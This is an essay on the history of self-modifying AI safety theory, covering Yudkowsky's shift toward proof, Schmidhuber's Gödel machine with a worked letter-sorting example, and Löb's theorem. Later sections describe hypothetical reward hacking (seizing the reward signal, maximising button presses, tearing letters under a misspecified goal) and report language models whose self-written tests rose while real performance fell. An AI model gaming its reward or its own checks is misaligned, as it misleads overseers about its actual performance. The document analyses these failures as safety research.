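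A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process in this sense. Roko accepted that an AI which maximises expected utility will not knowingly change its utility function, but had seen no evidence that other minds become such maximisers when they modify themselves. Roko's example was a program that outputs A, then B, then A again, forever. If the program preferred one state to the other, it would stay in that state. Another commenter replied that the program could be maximising a utility function that gives 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that if whole histories count, every possible agent maximises something.

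Roko's point is a good argument against anyone who expects intelligence to produce stable goals automatically, since a mind that isn't a maximiser may have no fixed ranking to protect. It is a weaker argument against a designer who plans to build in the ranking and then prove that it will stay. Yudkowsky agreed in the discussion that humans are not expected-utility maximisers, but he stood by the insight.

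### Probability theory as a standard

Yudkowsky writes in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) that reading *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, led him to drop the 2001 theories themselves.

A puzzle in the essay gives an idea of the exactness he admired. A mathematician has two children. If someone asks her whether at least one is a boy and she says yes, the chance that both are boys is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely families remain (boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy). But suppose she simply remarks, without being asked, that at least one is a boy. If she had one of each, she could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so those families count for half as much:

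P(two boys | she mentions a boy) = (1/4 × 1) / (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The answers differ because of an assumption about how she chose what to say, and the calculation forces the solver to state it.

In 2001, Yudkowsky had thought of Bayes's rule, the formula behind this calculation, as one neat tool among many. Jaynes presented probability theory as a set of laws. He solved a problem in several valid ways, got the same answer each time, and found the faulty step when someone else's answer differed. Yudkowsky saw nothing like this in proposals for Friendly AI. No two agreed, and their inventors defended them by saying they saw no reason for the proposals to fail, a weakness his own ideas shared.

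He decided to accept a design choice only if he understood it deeply enough to see that no alternative would work. His old theories "were not close to this standard", so he threw them out. He began studying probability theory and decision theory (the mathematics of choosing between actions), hoping to extend them to minds that think about and modify themselves.

Some evidence from the time supports this part of the story. In his May 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky linked to Jaynes's book and said that reasoning which did not follow Bayes's rule appeared to be mathematically impossible, though he said he could be wrong. Two years earlier he had written that he usually distrusted mathematics. He could not remember whether he read the book before or after he recognised his folly.

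This motive comes closest to a demand for proof. Yudkowsky compared his new standard to mathematical proof, in which a single wrong step can lead anywhere. But he was describing how a researcher should think, not requiring an AI to prove something about each of its rewrites. Jaynes wrote about exact reasoning about uncertain things. A theory that met his standard might imply that a design has a one-in-a-million chance of losing its goals, and people would then have to decide whether to accept the risk.

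Yudkowsky also distinguished precision from formality, saying that inventing a new logic was not the same as saying something precisely. He valued precision partly because it saves time. A book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl made him realise how much effort he might have wasted on improvised logics and special cases. This is a good reason to be precise about any difficult subject, even one that poses no danger.

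### Knowing that the ground is safe

Before 2002, Yudkowsky had argued for moving ahead at full speed, believing he had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake. He came to think that even an excellent argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. Someone with clever reasons for stepping on a patch of ground can still be killed by the landmine under it. He decided that the only rule that would have saved him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

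He had also been comparing his project with its rivals, and now thought this was a mistake, because even the best project could kill everyone. Following the rule meant admitting that he was not ready to write code. He expected to lose respect among AI researchers, who took people more seriously if they had a program or at least a plan to start one.

This rule sets when to start but leaves open what counts as knowing. Engineers rely on calculations, experience with similar bridges and load tests to know that a bridge is safe, usually without a formal proof. Caution might also have led Yudkowsky away from AI altogether. One commenter asked whether he had reconsidered other routes, and quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence. He had offered his ideas to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million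 a year on such work. But he thought too few people cared enough to fund it, while computers kept getting faster.

The step from caution to proof is clearer in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a December 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". If each rewrite carries an equal and independent risk, a 99% chance of surviving them all requires a failure rate of about one in 100 billion per rewrite. No realistic amount of testing could establish that, and tests would be of little use if later versions of the AI were very different from those tested. A valid proof covering every rewrite would keep the risk from accumulating, provided that its assumptions were true and the hardware worked. The argument is strong, but he wrote this version four years after he began asking for proof, so it cannot show what persuaded him at the time.

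Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, challenged the rule in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a project that waited for it would be unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

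That reply works for a project deciding whether to launch its own AI. Neither the reply nor Yudkowsky's rule helps if somebody less careful launches one in the meantime. Legg's point about missing things is harder to dismiss, because the property to be proved might depend on details of the AI that nobody has designed yet.

The essay itself does not make the connection with proof, but another reader did. This reader argued that a robust solution would have to tie the code to a proof that it could not produce harmful outcomes. Otherwise, an arithmetic error might raise the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰.

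### The documents of May 2004

By May 2004, goal stability had become a separate technical problem. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists three things that Friendly AI requires:

1. Solving the technical problems involved in trying to "maintain a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". Yudkowsky called this "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".
2. "Choosing something nice to do with the AI." He put this about midway between the other two in theoretical difficulty.
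3. Finding a framework for an invariant that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". He called this "the hard part".

The invariant comes first in the list, although Yudkowsky thought it the easiest of the three. He gave two examples of how the third could go wrong. If the invariant is a reward button that people press when the AI pleases them, the AI may fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. If programmers train an AI to make people smile, it may fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A proof that the AI keeps its invariant would not prevent either result.

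Yudkowsky did not explain why the first problem was straightforward, and in October he would report a difficulty with it. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) announced the paper under its original title and said that it wasn't technical and concerned what a Friendly AI was supposed to do. He showed caution in the paper, writing that he would not trust any design until he saw that it worked, but he didn't say there which of his reasons had led him to the invariant. The 2008 essays don't settle this either, and none of them mentions the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber had published eight months before the paper.

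Yudkowsky was more specific in an online chat that a member of SL4 posted to the list on 27 May. James, the other person in the chat, had trouble seeing how anyone could make a provably safe AI. Yudkowsky answered that he would start with a well-specified invariant and build a process that "deductively (not probabilistically)" obeys it. The process would also have to build new versions of itself that could be deductively proven to obey the same invariant. So he was already asking for proof in the strict sense, at least for part of the problem.

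He immediately limited the claim. A mathematical proof can cover only what the AI controls almost perfectly, such as its own transistors, because the results of its actions in the outside world are uncertain. Even transistors sometimes fail, but he thought designers could extend the approach by combining unreliable parts. For example, if three independent circuits each make an error one time in a thousand and the computer uses the majority result, it will be wrong at most about three times in a million. He admitted that his understanding of some parts of the overall problem was shaky.

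The Institute was more optimistic in its May newsletter. Emerson told donors that the theory of Friendliness had to be "sufficiently complete" before the AI project could responsibly begin. He reported strong progress on a formal theory and described *Creating Friendly AI* as an informal precursor to it. The Institute was already recruiting programmers and said suitable volunteers might be able to start immediately.

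Emerson also wrote that the AI would use a much more sophisticated architecture derived from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's later statement that he had thrown out all his old theories. Emerson was asking for money and had reason to make the project sound close to starting. Yudkowsky may have remembered abandoning more of his old theories than he did. The newsletter suggests that in 2004 the Institute still expected to develop its earlier ideas about how to build an AI, and that the larger change was in what it wanted to know before switching one on.

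The Institute had not yet settled what the invariant would be. An unchanging utility function would have been the simplest choice, but Yudkowsky had worried since his first work on Friendliness that an AI with one would not let anybody correct it. On 12 June, he wrote on SL4 that a Friendly AI would not have a fixed utility function. It would treat its own decisions as an approximation to what humanity would decide with more knowledge and time to think, and it might rewrite or replace itself if humanity would decide that it should. The relation between the AI's decisions and humanity's had to stay the same. To define that relation, he needed a general way to turn human decisions, which do not follow any utility function, into something an AI could use. He thought the theory had to go in that direction, but he was not sure how to state the definition formally.

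## How does the Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

The Gödel machine is Schmidhuber's design for a program that must prove a rewrite of itself worthwhile before making it. Safety was not his aim. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) complained that existing learning programs could improve their behaviour but not how they learned. Humans still had to invent better learning methods and prove that they were better, and he wanted a machine that would do both itself.

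Jürgen Schmidhuber named the Gödel machine after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a mathematical formula about its own provability. The machine refers to itself in a similar way, because its axioms include a description of its own program. It can therefore prove things about its own future behaviour, such as how long its search for proofs will take.

### A solver and a searcher

The machine starts with two programs running in parallel. One acts in the world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The other looks for rewrites and for proofs that they are useful. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, called them Solver and Searcher in an interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). He also described a scheduler that divides the computer's time between them. The Searcher can propose changes to all three, including itself.

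Suppose that a Gödel machine sorts letters in a post office. The solver reads addresses and moves the letters, while the searcher tries to find a better program. The machine runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and receives a reward, a number that arrives as an input, whenever it sorts a letter. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

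u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of the world around it, and r is the reward at each step. E_μ is the expected value, given a probability distribution μ for how the world responds. Designers could use a different function, such as one for the worst case. With the expected-value function, the machine loses reward while it searches for proofs, because the solver sorts nothing during the steps the searcher uses.

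### Axioms and proofs

The searcher begins with six kinds of axiom, which it accepts without proof.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the computer's memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computing and acting | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11" |
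| Environment | What the designers know about the world's responses | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability and statistics | The rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | What the memory holds at the start, including the program | Bits 7 to 9 start as "010" |
| Utility | The machine's overall goal | The formula above |

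Schmidhuber pointed out that a program can contain a description of itself without needing an endless series of copies, since one can write a program that prints its own code.

The searcher tries small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using six special instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, and a third deletes a line to save memory. A fourth selects a piece of code, which Schmidhuber called *switchprog*, as the proposed rewrite. The fifth copies part of the machine's memory into the proof as a fact with a time attached. For example, if four bits of memory are "1001" at step 7,775,555, the machine can read them instead of deducing their values from its starting state. The last instruction, *check*, tests whether the proof has reached the theorem that permits a rewrite.

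Only instructions that keep the proof valid can alter it, so the proof is easy to verify, however hard it was to find.

### The target theorem

Schmidhuber called the theorem that permits a rewrite the *target theorem*. It compares two possible futures. In one, the machine switches to the new program at step t₁, and in the other it carries on as it is. A single bit of memory, *switchbit*, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second:

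u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means that the state is the same except that *switchbit* has the value shown. The inequality means that switching to the new program at step t₁ yields more expected utility than leaving the old one running. The old program would keep searching for other rewrites, so the right-hand side includes the expected utility of any it might find later.

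Checking takes time, so t₁ is slightly in the future. When *check* finds a proof of the target theorem, it makes sure there is still time, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. The new program can then overwrite the solver, the searcher and the axioms, but not the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

The searcher does not have to calculate either utility exactly, only to prove which is greater.

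### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the letter-sorting machine has 1,000,000 steps left. A conveyor belt brings a letter every 10 steps, and each letter the machine sorts is worth one point. The solver shares the processor with the searcher and takes 20 steps per letter, so it misses every second one. If nothing changes, the machine will earn 50,000 points.

The searcher first considers a solver that relies on postcodes. It would sort a letter with a postcode in 10 steps, but a letter without one would take 30, during which the next two letters would go past unsorted. In this town 95% of letters have postcodes, so the new solver would earn about 91,000 points. But the axioms contain nothing about how common postcodes are. If no letters had them, the new solver would earn only about 33,000 points, fewer than the present solver. The searcher therefore cannot prove the target theorem,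 and the machine does not make a rewrite that would have gained it about 41,000 points.

The machine could record that 9,500 of the last 10,000 letters had a postcode, but it would still need an axiom connecting past letters with future ones.

The second rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install, during which the machine sorts nothing. It then sorts one letter every 10 steps, partly by deleting the searcher and using the time this frees. It would earn 999,000 / 10 = 99,900 points.

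That is far more than 50,000, but the machine must also account for what the old program might find if it kept searching. Suppose the searcher can prove from its own code that it would need at least 5,000 steps to find and check another proof. The old solver would sort 250 letters in that time. Even if the next rewrite were perfect and took no time to install, it could sort at most 99,500 letters in the remaining 995,000 steps. Waiting could therefore score at most 99,750 points, so the machine accepts the rewrite.

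If the searcher could rule out another proof for only the next 1,000 steps, the upper limit on the score from waiting would be 50 + 99,900 = 99,950 points. This argument would then fail, and the machine would keep its slow program until it found a better argument or a better rewrite.

### Why the machine does not settle for a small improvement

A simple self-improving program might accept the first change that helps and then get stuck at a version that no small change improves, even though better versions exist. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* is meant to rule this out. Under the theorem, if the machine has proved the target theorem for a rewrite, making that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This holds for any utility function that designers can state formally, provided that the axioms are consistent.

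The proof is short. The machine can either switch now or keep searching, and the value of searching already accounts for every rewrite it might find later and the delay in finding it. If searching were better, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

That last step requires the axioms to be true, since consistent axioms can still have false consequences. If the environment axioms wrongly imply that every letter has a postcode, the machine could validly prove that the postcode solver is optimal, then lose points by installing it in a town where few letters have postcodes.

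The theorem's "global" optimality is relative to the rewrites that this particular searcher could find in the time available, so it does not rule out a far better program that the searcher would never reach. The result follows almost directly from how Schmidhuber defined the target theorem, and he acknowledged that his paper needed no complex proofs because he had left them to the machine.

The first rewrite may replace the searcher, and the new searcher might then accept a harmful change. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) argued that the first proof must already take all later rewrites into account, because the value of the first rewrite depends on the ones it leads to. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he called this the main point of the self-referential design.

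This specifies what the machine has to prove but does not show that a proof exists. The sorting example avoids the difficulty because the accepted rewrite deletes the searcher. If the new program will keep rewriting itself, the old one has to prove that the new one's proofs can be trusted. Yudkowsky's 2004 objection, based on Löb's theorem, applies to this step.

### How the search divides its time

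There are infinitely many proof techniques, and some run forever, so the searcher cannot finish each one before starting the next. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each technique a share of the time according to its probability, which is lower for longer programs. If a technique w is a string of l bits, its probability P(w) can be 2⁻ˡ.

In each phase i of the search, the searcher runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and then undoes each technique's effects on the working memory. In phase 10, a 3-bit technique therefore gets up to 128 steps and a 10-bit technique gets one. These limits double in phase 11. A short program with a loop can write a long proof, so this method can find some long proofs much sooner than a search through all proofs in order of length.

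If some technique can find a proof in f steps, the searcher will find one in at most a constant multiple of f steps. Computer scientists often ignore such constants when comparing methods, and by that standard the search is as fast as the best technique. But the constant is about 1/P(w). For a technique 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of ordinary text, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, the searcher might need around 40 trillion years to reach that technique.

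Schmidhuber answered that the machine can rewrite its searcher. Its utility function counts every wasted step, so the machine has a reason to remove delays that the usual comparison leaves out. He also suggested that, after a success, the searcher could spend half its time building on the technique that had just worked. Both ideas could speed up later searches, but the machine still has to find its first proof with the original searcher.

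In 2006, Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist. He later explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that the overhead of proof search is too large to ignore in everyday problems, so his group also worked on neural networks, which are much more practical but have no such guarantee of optimality.

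### Limits of the guarantee

Even with unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, and the usefulness of a rewrite can depend on such a statement. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply is weak because a post office manager could try the postcode method for a week and adopt it if it worked, without proving anything about next week's letters.

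*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a more general result about programs that compare an AI with its proposed replacement and always answer yes or no. For sufficiently expressive AIs, no such program can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A program that never accepts a false improvement must therefore reject some real ones, whatever axioms its designers choose.

Schmidhuber also wrote that the machine would never get worse than its initial strategy. But that strategy includes the searcher, so if the searcher uses half of the machine's time and never finds a useful rewrite, the machine might do worse than the solver would have done alone.

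The guarantee also depends on what the designers put into the machine. For example, they could add an axiom that lets it accept a teacher's statements without proof. Schmidhuber thought this could greatly speed up the search but might be dangerous, since one false statement could lead to a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite. Physical computers make errors, so he suggested that a realistic version would treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

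### What happens to the utility function

The machine can also rewrite its utility function. Suppose a proposed program replaces "one point per letter" with "a million points per step, whatever happens". The machine would then score extremely well by the new function without sorting any letters. But the searcher compares the two futures using the old function, by which a machine that sorts no letters scores nothing. The searcher therefore cannot prove that the rewrite is useful, which Schmidhuber thought should be obvious.

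*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) contains much the same argument, but its AI needs to know less before it acts. That AI might approve a change to its memory because it expected a benefit and foresaw no harm. The Gödel machine has to prove that the benefit outweighs any harm, so it cannot approve a dangerous rewrite merely because it failed to think of the danger.

The machine may replace even its utility function if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. Suppose the axioms imply that the post office will award two million points to any machine that permanently gives up sorting letters and adopts the goal of sorting parcels. A letter-sorting machine would switch, because two million is more than it could ever get from letters. It would then evaluate further changes by how well they served parcel sorting.

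Schmidhuber also offered a relaxed target theorem, in which "greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to". A machine using it can make any change it proves will do no harm. For example, if the old function doesn't take into account whether letters get creased, a new program could come to prefer creasing them, as long as it sorted just as many.

A more serious problem is that the standard utility function counts rewards, which arrive as inputs. *Switchprog* cannot write directly to the input, but the machine can act on the world that supplies it. If the machine could prove that taking control of the reward signal would earn more points than sorting letters, the target theorem would permit a rewrite for that purpose. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 2004 with the example of an AI that maximises presses of a reward button.

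Schmidhuber described a milder case, in which a machine that gets the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever might delete most of its software, including the searcher. He said this could happen in "certain uninteresting environments" and did not treat it as a danger.

### Proof compared with insight

Both the seed AI of 2001 and the Gödel machine could in principle rewrite almost everything about themselves. They differ mainly in what they require before making a change.

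| | Seed AI using heuristic self-understanding | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What permits a change | The AI's own prediction that the change will serve its goals | A proof that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing the search |
| What can change | All its code, and its goals as it learns what the programmers meant | All its software, including the searcher, axioms and utility function, but not the clock or inputs |
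| Useful changes it misses | Those it does not think of or misjudges | Those it does not find or cannot prove in time |
| Harmful changes it accepts | Those whose harm it fails to foresee | Those that are provably useful only because the axioms or utility function are wrong |

Insight would make it easier to adopt the memory module that picks a varied set of past cases. The seed AI could adopt it once it understood why variety helps its planning. A Gödel machine would have to prove that the new way of selecting cases raises its expected utility over the rest of its life, which would require suitable axioms about the problems it will face.

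Requiring proof works better in the case of the AI that stops retrieving accident records because they rarely help with its programming work. A Gödel machine whose utility function penalized accidents would have to prove that the time saved was worth any increase in accidents. It would probably fail to prove this, and so would keep retrieving the records. But the proof could be easy if the machine's axioms wrongly implied that accidents never happen.

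Schmidhuber compared proof with a third method, measuring results. His earlier "success-story algorithm" periodically undid changes that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. He grouped it with Lenat's work and thought that such methods did not necessarily lead to provably optimal changes. Measurement also takes time. Fully testing a program over the machine's whole life would use up that life, so the machine could test only one program. A proof can sometimes establish the result in advance. Later designs that borrow the Gödel machine's name often return to measurement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, replaces the proof with a statistical certificate.

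The 2001 plan relied on an AI's judgement of its own changes, and *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives some evidence of how that can fail. It studied language models that repeatedly rewrote a program and also wrote the tests for it. The program's scores on these tests could rise while its real performance fell, partly because the tests could share the program's mistaken assumptions. The paper's remedy was to compare the old and new programs on a few hidden trials, tell the model only whether the change had passed, and undo the change if it was clearly worse. This is only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's design, because he had imagined an AI with a much deeper understanding of itself, although his wisdom tournaments could also share the AI's mistaken assumptions.

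*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an AI that rewrites itself indefinitely. The risks of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, while the chances of accepting a good one must add up without limit. A constant risk per rewrite fails the first condition, and a check that gradually stops accepting anything can fail the second. The paper finds that a classifier that sorts changes into safe and unsafe with some errors does far worse than a verifier, even when it can meet both conditions. This favours proof if the AI can keep finding changes that a verifier will approve. Finding such changes was the practical difficulty with the Gödel machine.

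Unlike the Gödel machine, the 2001 design allowed for the possibility that an AI would discover its designers had chosen the wrong goal, though it did not guarantee this. Suppose the post office rewards the machine for every letter it sorts and forgets to penalise damage. A seed AI that worked as Yudkowsky hoped would treat the instruction as evidence of what the post office wanted, and might realise that people prefer their letters intact. A Gödel machine could tear every letter after validly proving that this was the best action under the goal it had been given.

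## What did Yudkowsky take from the Gödel machine, and where did he think it failed?

In October 2004, Yudkowsky asked the members of SL4 for help with what he called "a difficulty with AI reflectivity". A reflective AI reasons about itself, and his example was the Gödel machine. He thought the machine would run into trouble if it replaced its *proof verifier*, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. He argued that the machine would have to prove that any statement the new verifier accepts is true before adopting it.

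Suppose the letter-sorting machine considers a new version of itself that searches for proofs twice as fast. This version would find later rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. The machine can't inspect them because it hasn't found them yet. It can conclude only that the new version will make a rewrite after its verifier accepts a proof that the rewrite is useful. To conclude that the rewrite will actually be useful, it also needs the premise that whatever the verifier accepts is true.

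Schmidhuber had suggested that the value of a very similar rewrite might be easy to prove, because he thought doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher would certainly be worth the negligible time the change took, whatever its exact utility. If Yudkowsky was right, that proof was missing a step.

### Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky based his objection on Löb's theorem, which he said the logician Alfred Tarski had used to argue that no consistent language can contain its own definition of truth. Tarski could not have used it, because he published his result in the 1930s and Löb published his in 1955. The error doesn't affect the objection, which needs only Löb's theorem, a result about proof rather than truth.

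Take a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, and T can represent strings as numbers, so it can express the statement "T has a proof of P". Logicians write this as □P. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. For T to vouch for its own proofs of P, it would have to prove □P → P, or "if P has a proof, then P". Löb's theorem is:

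If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore vouch in advance for its proofs of P only if it can already prove P.

According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering a question from the American logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability is provable. T proves that □H implies H, so by Löb's theorem H is provable.

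Löb's proof resembles a joke argument about Santa Claus, which also came up in the thread. The argument starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If the sentence is true, its condition holds, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument cannot be carried out in arithmetic, because arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Löb's proof instead uses provability, which arithmetic can define.

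Gödel's method gives a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). The proof also relies on three standard facts about T. If T proves a statement A, it also proves □A, by checking the proof. T can prove that if A → B and A are both provable, then so is B. T can also prove □A → □□A, which means that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. By the construction of S, T proves S → (□S → P).
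3. T can prove that step 2 is provable, so it proves □S → □(□S → P).
4. It follows that T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
5. T also proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
6. Combining this with the assumption in step 1, T proves □S → P.
7. Step 6 is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
8. T can check that proof, so it proves □S.
9. From steps 6 and 8, T proves P.

Suppose that T could prove itself sound, so that it proved □P → P for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every P. The sorting machine could prove both that a new program earns more points than the old one and that it earns fewer.

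Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that when P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement "If 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel stated the theorem at the end of his 1931 paper and outlined a proof, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains.

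The restriction still lets the machine use the conclusion of any proof it has in memory, because it can check every line. Löb's theorem becomes a problem when the machine has to rely on proofs it has not seen, including all those that a later version of itself will find.

### Tolerating doubt

Michael Roy Ames, a member of SL4, wondered whether the problem mattered outside logic. In a reply on 19 October, he asked whether Yudkowsky was planning to build a Gödel machine. Ames said that people don't "go up in flames" over such puzzles, because they accept a reasonable amount of doubt and move on. He thought designers could let an AI do the same and could make the permitted doubt as small as they liked. He considered the Santa Claus argument a paradox only for toy systems, because a system connected to the real world can look outside itself for an answer. He also wanted an AI to test its improvements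 in the world even if it had proved them correct.

Ames was right that testing can expose a false axiom, but testing is less useful for judging a verifier. A trial can show that the rewrites a new verifier has approved so far are good, but not that the ones it approves much later will be. A single bad rewrite could be enough to ruin the machine.

Accepting a small doubt is harder than Ames suggested, because somebody has to work out how small it is. The Gödel machine calculates averages over possible states of the world, but it has no way to assign a probability to a mathematical statement such as "my axioms are consistent". Assigning probabilities might not remove the difficulty anyway. Fallenstein and Soares report that a later system, designed to use probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, ran into a closely related paradox.

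### "The same, but faster"

Goertzel thought Yudkowsky was asking the machine to prove too much. He admitted that he had not read Schmidhuber's paper for a while, but suggested a weaker requirement, that if the new verifier accepts a statement, either the statement is true or the old verifier would have accepted it too.

Wei Dai, a programmer known for early work on digital money, made the point more exactly. A Gödel machine looks for a faster theorem prover and does not need one that can prove more, so it only has to show that the new prover will prove a statement if and only if the old one will. Dai did not think this should be a problem.

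Löb's theorem does not prevent such a proof. The machine would be proving a claim about two programs, just as it might prove that two sorting routines always put a list in the same order. If the programs are identical, the claim is trivial. Programmers have verified fast theorem provers in roughly this way, by proving that a small, simple checker would accept a proof of everything the fast one accepts.

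On 21 October, Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's machine has to prove that a rewrite raises expected utility, and that doing the same thing faster is not always an improvement. He imagined a Gödel machine whose initial program presses a button that gives it the equivalent of a nasty electric shock, so that a rewrite doubling the program's speed would also double the number of shocks.

The same applies to the search for proofs. A faster search helps if it finds good rewrites and does harm if it finds bad ones. Dai had shown how the machine could trust the new verifier as much as the old one, but to prove that the switch is worthwhile, it also needs a reason to trust the old one. Yudkowsky thought the designers would have to add an assumption that the system works, but he did not know how they could do this without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

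Yudkowsky explored one such assumption in another message. Theory-0 is the machine's original system, and Theory-1 is the same system with an added axiom that Theory-0 is consistent. A machine that uses Theory-1 can build a successor and prove it consistent if the successor uses Theory-0. But Theory-0 can't prove its own consistency, so the successor couldn't approve any further rewrites.

Even the added axiom is weaker than the machine needs, because a consistent system can prove falsehoods. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, for example, it stays consistent when somebody adds the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". So a machine could not conclude from the consistency of its successor's axioms that everything the successor proved was true.

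### Yudkowsky's patch

Yudkowsky suggested that separating the verifier from the rest of the machine, and using a different test for changes to each, might rescue the design. To rewrite anything except the verifier, the machine would prove that the change raised expected utility, assuming that the verifier accepted only correct theorems. He was not sure this assumption was allowable. To replace the verifier, the machine would ignore utility and prove that the old verifier would accept every proof the new one accepts.

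This would stop the verifier from becoming more permissive, but the machine could no longer change everything about itself by a single standard. The designers would have to fix some parts permanently, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest of the machine. Yudkowsky thought this weakened Schmidhuber's claim that the machine was fully self-modifying.

The old system would also have to contain a complete description of itself, including the rule for replacing verifiers, and then prove that the new system fitted inside it. Yudkowsky had not seen the mathematics for this in Schmidhuber's paper or anywhere else. Since he had not worked out his argument formally, he warned that it might have a catastrophic flaw.

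Even if the patch worked, Yudkowsky did not see how the machine would determine that a new verifier was better. The test is too weak for that, since a verifier that rejected every proof would never accept anything the old one rejected, and so would pass.

He also wanted more from a seed AI, such as the ability to weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics. A classical mathematician may accept a proof that a certain number exists even if it gives no way to find the number, while an intuitionist requires a way to construct it. Under the patch, an AI with a classical verifier could switch to an intuitionistic one, because the classical verifier already accepts every proof the intuitionistic one would. An AI that started with an intuitionistic verifier could never switch to a classical one, even if it had good reasons to.

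Paul Fidika, another list member, doubted that any arrangement of separate parts would help. He set the seed AI an impossible problem, to print the first *incompressible* string of a given length, meaning a string that no program shorter than itself can print. Suppose the AI's program is a million bits long, the string must be two million bits long, and describing the task takes a few thousand bits. If the AI printed the right answer, its program and the description would together form a program much shorter than two million bits that printed the string, contradicting the definition of incompressible.

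Fidika extended the argument to show that the AI could not even recognise a design that could solve the problem. If it could, a short program could offer it every possible design in turn until it accepted one, then run that design to get the answer. He concluded that an AI must take complexity from its environment to improve beyond a certain point, and that the resulting delays would rule out a hard takeoff.

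The argument sets a real limit, but as Fidika noted, that limit applies to every computable intelligence, including humans if they are computable. The argument does not show that curing a disease or designing a better processor requires anything like printing incompressible strings. It also leaves Yudkowsky's question open, because an AI with no interest in such strings would still have to decide whether to trust its successor's proofs.

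### The missing theory of expected utility

Dai then argued that the machine did not need separate tests. Its designers could choose the axioms so that there was only one way to prove that a new verifier raised expected utility. The machine would have to prove that the new verifier accepted exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster.

"How do you do this?" Yudkowsky asked on 22 October. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the right answer. Chess programs, for example, use alpha-beta search to skip lines of play that can't affect their choice of move, and this provably gives the same result as examining every line. But a useful shortcut may work only some of the time. The machine would then have to prove something about how often the shortcut works and what happens when it fails.

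Yudkowsky knew of the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced for expected utility, but he had never seen the whole subject formalized as set theory has been. He had also found no theory that would let a program prove the expected utility of another program that rewrites programs. He expected such a theory would have to deal with Gödel's results. As far as he knew, nobody had solved these problems or perhaps even considered them.

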